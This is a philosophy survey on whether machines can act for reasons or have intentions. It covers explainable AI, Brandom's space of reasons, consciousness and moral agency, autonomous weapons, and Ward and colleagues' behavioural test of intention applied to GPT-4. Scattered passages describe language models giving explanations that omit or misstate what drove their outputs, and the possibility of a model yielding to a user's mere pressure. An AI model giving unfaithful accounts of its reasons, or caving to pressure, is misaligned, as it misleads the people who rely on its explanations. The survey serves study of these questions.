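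### Graff's two objections

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Baum and colleagues and against Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). Zerilli holds that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for us to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks what the system does. He relies on Dennett's intentional stance. If we suppose a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, we can predict that it will choose one of the best few moves, and we can judge the move it makes.

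Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that explanations of opaque models fit neither.

On theories of the first family, which includes Davidson's, a reason explanation identifies causes of the action or dispositions to act. Graff objects that it is unclear how the causes and dispositions inside an opaque model could amount to the attitude of counting something in favour. In the hospital's network, for example, a second line raises the score, but this effect seems to fall short of the network's taking the line to be evidence of an allergy.

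This is a reason for doubt more than a proof. It is also unclear how a pharmacist's nerve cells give her the attitude that an allergy counts against amoxicillin, and nobody concludes that she lacks it. But in her case we have other evidence that she has it. If she learns that the allergy note belongs to another patient, she stops counting it against the drug. She also uses what she knows about the allergy in other ways, such as warning the patient about related drugs, and she gives the allergy less weight if the infection is life-threatening and nothing else will treat it.

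A functionalist could say that taking something as a reason consists in having enough dispositions like these. This account would be better than one that requires only influence on the outcome, because it would explain why position was not the shoppers' reason: they would have rejected it as irrelevant if someone had pointed it out. It would also fit Graff's view of the hospital's network, which responds to a second line in only one way and cannot learn that line breaks are irrelevant unless someone retrains it. Critics could still raise Kripke's objection that dispositions determine only what someone would do, not what she should do, but this is as much a problem for dispositional accounts of people's reasons as for those of machines' reasons.

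Graff's second family is interpretative theories, which hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, as Anscombe's man at the pump can say what he is pumping for. We must also be able to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff argues that opaque models and the programs that explain them do not meet these conditions.

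A chess computer seems to have one recognisable concern, which is to win. It is much harder to say what the hospital's network is concerned about. Accuracy is a doubtful candidate because, although training adjusted the weights to reduce errors, the trained network does nothing to check or improve its accuracy. LIME also provides nothing beyond the 0.87 to explain why a second line should matter.

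Zerilli could answer that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are worth having if they help us predict and assess decisions, whatever happens inside the system. Graff worries that these explanations create false expectations and may lead people to rely on a system too much. Staff who heard that the rash was the network's reason would expect the network to treat "None known, asked mother" as good news. Graff therefore recommends calling such explanations causal. Herbert would lose little by this, since an engineer can describe everything in the table of bribes as facts about what the scores depend on.

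### Models that answer and provers that show their premises

Graff's case concerns opaque models and separate methods for explaining them. Suppose the hospital replaced the whole assistant with a language model. The model recommends azithromycin, and when the doctor asks why, it answers that the child is allergic to penicillins. The doctor asks why that matters, and the model says that another dose of penicillin could cause a dangerous reaction. When the doctor mentions that the child had measles at the time of the rash, the model says that the allergy is now doubtful and suggests testing for it.

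This meets much of the second objection. The model can answer questions about why something matters, and its answers express a concern that anyone would recognise. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and models sometimes leave out considerations that affected an output or cite ones that didn't. So whether the objection applies depends on the model and the decision. To check an answer, the doctor could change the facts the model cites and see whether its recommendation changes, as it should if the recommendation was based on those facts.

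The concern might also be superficial. If the hospital instructed the model to argue for the cheapest drug, it might do that just as fluently. A pharmacist can also argue for a view she doesn't hold, as in a training exercise, but she would still refuse to hand over the penicillin. So it would be worth finding out which considerations still affect what the model does, and not just what it says, when its instructions change.

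The first objection is harder to assess for a language model. It can drop a consideration when someone shows that it is false, and it can use the same fact to answer many different questions, so it has more of the relevant dispositions than the hospital's network. If having such dispositions is all it takes to treat something as a reason, a language model could do so to some degree, but if more is required, giving fluent answers is not enough.

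A theorem prover, by contrast, is transparent, since we can read every premise and rule that led to line 6. If opacity were the whole problem, the prover would be the clearest example of a machine with reasons. But apart from the rule in line 3, nothing in its code treats the allergy as counting against the drug. On the undemanding functional picture, that rule is enough. On Graff's view, we would seem to have a complete causal explanation but still no reason explanation.

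The prover can also answer only a short series of questions. If a user asks why the rules forbid amoxicillin, it can display the allergy and the rule, and this answer is certain to be accurate. It has nothing to display if the user then asks why an allergy should matter, because the rule is a premise. The language model can answer many more such questions, but its answers are less certain to be true. A hybrid could combine these abilities if the language model had to base its answers on the proof that actually controlled the cabinet. Its first answer would then be reliable, but its account of why allergies matter would need separate testing.

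### The space of reasons

Some philosophers think that being open to questions is part of having reasons, not just evidence of it. Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. He denied that we are describing what is going on in her. A smoke alarm reliably responds to smoke, but it cannot justify anything, so on this view it does not know there is a fire.

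Robert Brandom turned this idea into a detailed account of what people do when they make claims. When the pharmacist tells a colleague that a patient is allergic to penicillins, she undertakes a commitment. It obliges her to accept what follows from her claim, such as that amoxicillin could harm the patient, and to defend the claim if the colleague asks how she knows. Her entitlement to the commitment depends on whether she has adequate grounds. If the colleague shows her that the note belongs to someone else, she loses her entitlement and ought to withdraw the claim. As long as she is entitled to the claim, the colleague may repeat it to a doctor and refer the doctor to her for the grounds.

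In what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, each player keeps track of what the other is committed and entitled to. Each move changes what the players ought to do, not just what they are likely to do.

An obvious objection to including machines, then, is that they produce sentences without committing themselves to anything. Sambrotta (2026) argues along these lines in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* that current language models conform to regularities but do not follow rules. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) uses Brandom's account to argue that if we cannot hold machines responsible for what they do, that also affects when their outputs can give us reasons for belief. For example, if the colleague had relied on a machine's claim, they could not pass the doctor's challenge back to anyone who had vouched for it.

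In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to reach a more favourable conclusion. He argues that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. On his view, any system that can take part in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons can have a place in the space of reasons.

The implied test is to challenge the model's claims in conversation. Suppose a language model has recommended azithromycin because of the allergy, and the doctor shows it that the note came from another patient's file. The model should withdraw the claim about the allergy and reconsider the recommendation, but keep any claims it supported in other ways. If the doctor then says only that she is in a hurry and wants the model to agree with her, it should not give way. A model that gave way to both challenges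 would not be keeping track of what it was entitled to say.

Defenders of the objection could reply that passing this test would show only that the model makes the right moves, not that the rules bind it. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, argues that we can restate Brandom's talk of treating people as committed or entitled as talk about dispositions, and that his theory therefore fails to separate norms from mere regularities. If so, we can't use Brandom's theory to say that people are bound by rules while machines merely conform to them. But this failure could equally be a reason to look for a better theory of norms, which might exclude machines.

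The test also demands too much if every agent must pass it. Brandom attributes intentional states only to language users. *Brandom and the brutes* argues that his general approach gives no good reason for this restriction, and Crelier, in *La agencia intencional no humana a la luz de razones*, cites empirical evidence against it. A dog that scratches at the door because it wants to go out seems to have a reason, although it cannot defend one. So skill at the game might be good evidence that a machine has reasons, even if an agent can have reasons without that skill.

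### Living up to a stated reason

Besides defending the reasons they give, people often go on to govern their conduct by them, as Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can be criticized if she hires someone with even less experience the next day. Anticipating this, she tends to make her later decisions consistent with the reason she gave. She may not have rejected the first applicant for that reason, but it can become the reason she acts on afterwards.

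Peters is answering philosophers who think that people's decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, because people also invent reasons. In an experiment these philosophers often cite, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly switched the pictures and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for picking the face they had rejected. But when they chose between the same faces later, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment with political statements, participants' opinions changed and the changes persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for their new opinions.

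These results support the claim that giving reasons can shape later choices. Peters accepts that they do not make the original explanations true. The results might also reflect a simple wish to be consistent, though such a wish is arguably one of the ways people come to live up to what they say.

A program like LIME doesn't change how the network it explains works. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It relies on ethnicity, but the program that explains it cites age, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation stays false until an engineer notices, since the explaining program can't make the system use age. Adding a link that let it do so usually wouldn't make sense. If the simple explanation controlled the output, the complicated network would be unnecessary, and the predictions would probably be less accurate.

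Language models blur this contrast, because one system produces both the decision and the explanation. If a model says that it avoided amoxicillin because of an allergy, that statement can affect its next recommendation in the same conversation. In a new conversation, it may have no record of what it said. To test whether a model's explanations regulate its later decisions, researchers could ask it to decide a series of similar cases, have it explain its first decision in only half of the trials, and check whether its later decisions fit the explanation better in that half. They could then repeat the later cases in a new conversation to see whether the effect carried over.

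Someone can act for a reason without regulating their later conduct by it. A pharmacist who withholds a drug on her last day at work, and never dispenses another, still withheld it for a reason. But we can rely on what people tell us about their reasons in large part because they do regulate their later conduct by them. The hospital assistant can display the allergy rule today and, if an engineer deletes that rule overnight, dispense amoxicillin to the same patient tomorrow without detecting any inconsistency.

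## Whether acting for reasons requires consciousness

Nothing suggests that the hospital assistant feels anything when it withholds a drug. If acting for a reason requires feeling, the assistant does not act for reasons, however accurately it displays its rules. The same might be true of a language model that could defend its recommendations at length.

"Consciousness" has two relevant senses. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when you burn your hand. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes such a state, roughly, as one poised to control thought and action directly. A pharmacist's belief that her patient is allergic is usually access conscious, because she can report it, remember it tomorrow and use it to choose a drug.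 Line 1 of the assistant's proof has a little of this availability, since the prover can use it and the result controls the cabinet. Machines can clearly make information available in this way, so the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness.

### Weapons and the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. Their objection applies even to weapons whose decisions are as good as a soldier's. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, summarises their two arguments. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a list of rules, and that machines can only follow rules. The second grants that a machine might reach the right decisions, but denies that it could reach them for the right reasons:

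1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs either a belief and a desire that together favour the action, or an attitude of taking some consideration as a reason.
3. A machine can have neither.
4. So a machine cannot act for any reason, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

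Step 2 allows for both Davidson's account and accounts on which an agent must take something as a reason. Purves and colleagues think a machine could not take something as a reason even in Mark Schroeder's sense, in which the agent finds herself thinking about the consideration when she thinks about the action.

Purves and colleagues support step 1 with two imaginary soldiers. The first is a racist who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy. He obeys the laws of war, but it still seems wrong to send him, probably because he acts for the wrong reasons. Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to the second soldier, a sociopath who is unmoved by killing and who, they suppose, cannot appreciate moral reasons.

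They consider this objection weighty but allow that it could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine that chose its own targets would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first would decide whom to kill. It might still be the better weapon, since it could spare civilians.

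Several replies concern step 1. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but might not. Madock objects that the argument would forbid even a war fought only between machines in an empty zone, where nobody gets hurt. This reply is weaker because the machines would make no life-and-death decisions, and because an objection that other considerations can outweigh does not forbid anything by itself.

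Step 3 matters more to whether machines can have reasons, and the example of the sociopath does not support it. Madock describes him as having no reasons at all, but a sociopath has beliefs and desires, and he might shoot because he wants a medal. He lacks moral reasons at most, while step 3 implies that a machine does not have any reasons.

One could support step 3 by claiming that beliefs, desires and similar attitudes require consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that Purves and colleagues did not claim this, although they suggested that moral judgement may need a "phenomenal quality". But in 2017 Jenkins and Purves, with Brian Talbot, claimed that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

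### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) explains why feeling might be necessary. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, but without empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies when they do some tasks, such as helping to decide who gets a job or goes to jail.

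Véliz considers a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, according to Véliz, but an instruction. A reason has to matter to the agent, and the robot neither cares about the person nor knows what aching arms feel like. For a system without feelings, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. This is a fair description of the bridge agent's ranked rules. The argument goes roughly as follows:

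1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz admits that nobody can prove step 3, but adds that nobody can prove that rocks don't feel, either. Step 2 is more controversial. Véliz supports it with an example in which someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that reason if it has never felt pain.

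Véliz also claims that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. This is harder to believe now than in 2021, because a language model may drop its claim that a patient is allergic when a doctor gives it a good reason to. Véliz could reply that this is not persuasion, because the model doesn't care what happens to the patient. But this reply assumes that a system without feelings cannot care, which step 2 was supposed to establish.

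### An agent with everything except feeling

Semler imagines a team that wants to build a robot capable of acting for moral reasons and being responsible for what it does. The team can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler agrees that the robot would need access consciousness, and argues that it could have all four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

The robot would have to be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory means that beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Semler argues that none of these states has an essential feel:

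- Beliefs: Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. She may never think about this, and believing it doesn't feel like anything, but she relies on it when she takes her passport to Zurich. The main theories identify beliefs with internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and none of these has to involve experience.
- Desires: Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she wants to write on it to share her knowledge. Neither desire need feel like anything. On a popular view, what makes a state a desire is that it works with beliefs to produce action.
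- Intentions: Ambre intends to raise her arm. The arm may feel heavy, but the intention has no feel of its own, and she may not notice that she has it.

Some theories tie desire to pleasure. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire. This objection doesn't refute every such theory, because someone might enjoy the thought of getting what she wants before she gets it.

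A more general difficulty is that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. Semler's examples therefore show that a belief needn't come with a feeling, but not that a being without any feelings could have beliefs. Kaitlyn's belief could lack any feel of its own and still depend on her ability to think about Switzerland consciously. Some philosophers hold that mental states get their content from experience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that beliefs and desires would then require consciousness. Others, several of whom *Artificial Persons* (2026) mentions, argue that AI systems may have beliefs, desires or conceptual understanding without consciousness.

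The robot would also need moral concepts. Toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they do not yet have such concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Pain is a difficult case, since part of what we know about pain is how it feels. But we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people without feeling their pain. A robot with only this concept could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

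The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares such an agent to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by touch. She could draw most of the conclusions sighted people draw about red things, but would not grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler replies that the woman could learn these connections from other people or from brain science, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red.

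The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer way that would injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice that the bystander would get hurt, count this against the short way, and let it change his route. Véliz holds that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler answers that people often make moral decisions when they feel no pull or feel pulled the other way. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without feelings playing any part, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

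Semler's account of how an agent counts something as a reason is the least convincing part of this. She says it is enough that the information "features as a reason in evaluating potential actions". This is circular, so it doesn't explain what it is to take something as a reason. But adding a feeling to the account would not obviously solve the problem. The climber who loosened his hold was terrified, and he still didn't let go for a reason.

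Finally, the robot would need moral understanding, since it could otherwise follow a moral rulebook with no more understanding than the man in the Chinese room. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the relevant abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same for similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. People can also understand the importance of experiences they have never had. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, for example, without knowing what suffering is like for an octopus.

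Véliz agrees that we don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but Véliz thinks they can do so only because they have some idea of what pain is like. Semler concedes that the people in her examples all have feelings, and that no existing being has moral understanding without them. She replies that a little experience helps less than we might expect. Mel's ordinary sadness, for instance, does not enable her to understand depression. Semler concludes that her opponents still have to explain why it would not be enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it.

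It is reasonable to require that an agent understand the reasons it acts for, and this is hard for a robot without feelings, which could know that pain is bad only from what people say and do. But a pharmacist also learns most of what she knows about drugs from other people, and we still say she understands why penicillin is dangerous for some patients. Experience might still teach us how bad pain is in a way that no description could. If so, the robot might understand less than we do, but it could still understand something.

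### Caring without feeling

The robot might have all four capacities and still not care about anyone. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone cannot motivate moral action. When we think of injuring someone, we remember what pain feels like, and this helps to stop us.

Semler replies that people sometimes help others for those people's sake, or because it is right, regardless of how helping will make them feel. This shows that pleasure is not always the goal, but it does not show that feeling is unnecessary. A man might help his friend without seeking pleasure, yet be able to care about his friend only because he can feel.

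She also argues that the robot could have desires, including a desire that other people be well off. The robot might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would not enjoy satisfying them. This answers Hume's point better, because a desire could combine with a belief to produce action even if it involved no feeling. Véliz would need to add that such a desire is not a form of caring.

The way we blame people gives Semler some support. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane and drives over him, because stopping or turning back would take time and nobody is watching. We can call Travis ruthless because of what he wants and what he is indifferent to, without asking what he felt. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can also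 show a lack of good will, and be blameworthy in a sense that does not imply they deserve punishment. Véliz could reply that we judge Travis harshly partly because we assume he knows what pain is like.

### A habitual driver and an unfeeling duplicate

Semler uses driving to show that people can act without being conscious of what they are doing. A driver may brake for a child without noticing that she has braked, and a woman driving home out of habit might stop at a red light while thinking about dinner. Requiring people to feel the pull of a reason when they act on it seems too strong, because it would mean that the woman did not stop for a reason and that people do not act for reasons in much of what they do from habit.

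But the driver may have had a faint experience of the light without paying attention to it. Even if she didn't, she is a conscious person who could have turned her attention to the road at any moment. Semler distinguishes the question of whether a particular action needs consciousness from the question of whether a being without any consciousness could be an agent. The driver example is evidence about the first question, but Semler's conclusion and Véliz's objection are about the second.

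A better test case is a functional duplicate of the pharmacist, whose internal states have the same causes and effects as the pharmacist's but who has no experiences. The duplicate reads "rash after amoxicillin" in a note, withholds the drug and explains why. If a colleague shows her that the note belongs to another patient, she changes her mind. On Semler's view, she can act for a reason, and for a moral reason if she wants to spare the patient harm. Véliz would doubt that the harm is a reason for her, because it cannot matter to her.

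We could explain and predict everything the duplicate does by citing the same considerations we cite for the pharmacist. We could also correctly say that the duplicate would have dispensed the amoxicillin if there had been no sign of an allergy. It would be strange if these explanations gave the pharmacist's reasons but only described causes in the duplicate. But someone who thinks that content depends on experience would accept this result and say that the duplicate has no belief about the allergy. The example specifies what her states do, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough for belief.

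Such a duplicate might also be impossible. Philosophers introduced zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If physicalism is true, an exact physical copy of the pharmacist would have her experiences too. Physicalism would not settle whether a machine that matched only her functions would be conscious.

### Moral reasons and other reasons

Suppose the duplicate turns on a lamp because she wants to read a label. She doesn't need to know what pain feels like to see a reason to turn on the lamp. So even if Véliz is right that understanding pain requires having felt it, the duplicate could still act for reasons that have nothing to do with pain.

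Véliz makes broader claims that would rule this out too, including that robots have no desires and that a zombie's goals are not its own because nothing moves it. But these claims depend on a theory of desire, not on anything special about morality. Step 3 of the argument about weapons is equally broad and needs similar support.

Semler, by contrast, argues that any agent that can act for reasons can act for a moral reason as long as it has the right belief and desire, such as a belief that helping a stranger is right and a desire to do what is right. Someone could accept that a machine without feelings can act for reasons but doubt that it could have that belief or desire.

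A pharmacist might withhold amoxicillin only because the rules forbid it and she wants to keep her job, or she might withhold it to protect the patient. If Véliz is right, the hospital assistant could never withhold the drug to protect the patient. It might still do so because the rules forbid it, if it had something like a belief about the rules and a desire to follow them.

In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems, including language models, cannot act intentionally because they lack mental states. She also argues that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong, even if their outputs are accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Purves and colleagues object to autonomous weapons on similar grounds, but Semler's argument does not assume that a machine would have to feel anything to act for a reason.

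## When an intention can be attributed to a machine

A pharmacist gives azithromycin instead of amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to amoxicillin. She intends to prevent an allergic reaction, and she foresees that the hospital's stock of azithromycin will fall by one box. She also gives the patient a faulty box by accident, because nobody could have known that the batch was faulty. The hospital assistant could cause the same effects, but it is not obvious that it would intend any of them.

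### Intended, foreseen and accidental outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car. So he intended to get the money and only foresaw the loss of the car.

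An outcome's likelihood does not determine whether someone intended it. In another of their examples, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Even if the patient dies, the robot intended the less likely outcome, survival.

People can also get what they want by accident. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Like the climber whose hands shook, Louis brings about what he wanted without doing it intentionally.

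People can intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment" and, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, lists some functions of intentions. Someone who intends an outcome has to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting plans, and tracks whether her attempts are succeeding. The pharmacist and the assistant both look for another drug. The pharmacist also checks that she has picked up the right bottle, but the assistant cannot detect that the drawer has jammed unless an engineer has added a sensor.

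### The intentional stance

To decide whether a machine has intentions, Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting its behaviour. We can treat it as a physical mechanism, or we can take the intentional stance, which means working out what it ought to do given the beliefs and desires it would be sensible to attribute to it. If the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "usefully and voluminously", a phrase quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), then the machine is by Dennett's definition an intentional system.

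This seems to make attribution too easy. Even a thermostat would have beliefs and desires about the temperature, since attributing them helps us predict when the heating will come on. If attributing a belief only has to be useful to an observer, then whether something has that belief seems to depend on who is observing it.

Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a hundred steps without calculating what every cell will do. A glider consists only of cells, but the pattern is real because describing it saves a great deal of calculation and anyone who missed it would miss something about the grid.

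On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour. A physicist might predict the pharmacist's movements by tracking every particle in her body, but a fellow pharmacist can predict from one line in the notes that the patient will not get amoxicillin, whether she telephones the doctor, writes to him or reaches for another box. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour without either being wrong, so his reply does not guarantee a single correct list of someone's intentions. But it makes attributions depend on facts about the system and not just on the observer's interests.

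List goes further and treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He would attribute choices to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" explains everything it does.

List also excludes chess computers, because a fixed function from each position to the next move would describe them equally well. This argument is less convincing, since nobody could write out that function for every position without mentioning which moves the program scores highest. List notes this possible objection.

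The hospital assistant is more like the thermostat, because we can explain everything it does by citing the score, the threshold, the proof and the list of drugs. A language model that can discuss the allergy, order a test and revise its plan is a better candidate for having intentions. Even so, we cannot tell from the stance which outcomes a system intends. We would predict that the assistant will withhold amoxicillin from patients with a recorded allergy whether we took its aim to be preventing reactions or obeying the rules.

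### Would it have done the same if the outcome were certain anyway?

Ward and colleagues turn the question about Bob's insurance into a formal test. They begin with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. It contains a decision, some events that the decision may affect, and a utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Each event also depends on background circumstances outside the agent's control. In Bob's model, arrows go from his decision to the insurance payment and to Alice's car. An arrow also goes from the payment to his utility, but none goes there from the car.

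The agent follows a policy, a rule that selects a decision on the basis of what the agent observes. Let π be the policy it chose, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes that π brings about. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when the outcomes in Y would happen anyway

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. If making those outcomes certain removes the advantage of π over π′, then they were the agent's reason for choosing π.

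The condition about smaller sets deals with actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and none of these benefits alone would have persuaded her. The test therefore has to make all three certain together. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but adding this to the set makes no difference, so she did not intend it.

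We can apply the test to two invented versions of the hospital assistant. Both withhold amoxicillin from the allergic patient and dispense azithromycin. Both gain 1 point for using amoxicillin, because it is the hospital's first choice for chest infections. The first version gains 10 points if the patient has no reaction, and the second gains 10 points if the treatment breaks no rule. Suppose that amoxicillin would certainly cause a reaction and azithromycin certainly would not. Azithromycin is then worth 10 points to either version. The value of amoxicillin depends on what we make certain:

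| What would happen anyway | Amoxicillin, first version | Amoxicillin, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The patient has no reaction | 11 | 1 |
| The treatment breaks no rule | 1 | 11 |

The first version intended to prevent a reaction, because amoxicillin would have been the better choice if a reaction were impossible. The second intended only to satisfy the rule. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them treat this patient.

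The original assistant has no utility function for us to consult. For such cases, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which we guarantee the outcome in the real world and see whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always maximises its utility, however we change its surroundings, and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly better result.

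Suppose the patient has had a treatment that makes a reaction impossible. The assistant still withholds amoxicillin, because the old note still produces line 1 and the rule applies. If the hospital instead exempts the patient from the rule, the assistant dispenses amoxicillin. By the behavioural test, the assistant intended to satisfy the rule and did not intend to prevent a reaction.

This is a little unfair to the assistant, since a pharmacist who hadn't heard about the treatment would also keep withholding the drug. The staff could tell her about it, but the assistant couldn't use the information even if they wrote it in the notes, because its rules mention allergies and drugs but never reactions. This gives a better argument for the same conclusion, because Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of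 the world, and the assistant has no model in which reactions occur.

It is less certain that the assistant intended to satisfy the rule. A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, because it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may apply to a very wide range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The test is therefore best used to identify which outcome an agent intended, once we have other grounds for thinking it has intentions.

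The definition also assumes that the behaviour was a decision. Ward and colleagues explain Louis's case by saying that he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle. But suppose he had recognised his uncle and then lost control of the car out of nerves. His beliefs would have been correct, and he still would not have killed his uncle intentionally. The definition gives the right answer here, because losing control isn't choosing a policy, but it doesn't explain what makes something a choice, which is a problem Davidson could not solve.

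### What was wrong with the earlier definition

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar definition in 2018. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it intends to influence the matter in question and the outcome is the best that its policy could produce. Ward and colleagues test this definition on a program that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible result, although its recommendations cannot make anyone fall asleep.

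The earlier definition implies that the program intends the user's watching only when the user is asleep, and not the ordinary watching that explains its choice of videos. Ward and colleagues avoid both results by making the outcome certain only in circumstances where the program's choice matters. If the user would have fallen asleep whatever the program recommended, the program did not intend the user to fall asleep.

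Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out indirect intent, which lawyers often care about. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the plane. He would still plant it if the passengers were going to die anyway, so under this definition he did not intend their deaths. The law can still treat him as a murderer, because he was almost certain that they would die. Indirect intent is one of Hal Ashton's seven requirements for a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues aim to meet the other six.

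### From a coin to a banana

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin cannot have been a sufficient reason for going there. A program that had trained with the coin in many places went to the coin wherever it was, although the two programs would have behaved the same way on the original levels.

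They then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that much stronger models have since replaced. In one conversation, the model had instructions to get the user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Under the test, the model intended both this step and the final result.

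The test worked less well in another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In both cases, the sentence changed something besides whether the user knew how to make the explosive, which was the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

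This is a general difficulty with language models, because often the only way to make a model certain of an outcome is to tell it the outcome is certain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing a description may alter what a model believes or may only lead it to play a role. The apple in the banana game suggests a partial remedy, which is to add a similar sentence that makes a different outcome certain. Researchers could also word each sentence in several ways and count an effect only if it persisted across the wordings. Ward and colleagues show single exchanges, so their examples illustrate the test more than they establish what GPT-4 intended.

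### Later tests

More recent work has tried to make such judgements less dependent on a few examples. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) starts with a record of what an autonomous system did and calculates an "intention quotient" and a measure of the system's agency. If the agency measure is too low or the quotient falls in a middle range, the method generates and analyses similar scenarios until it has enough evidence or reaches a preset limit. The method can therefore end without a verdict, which is useful.

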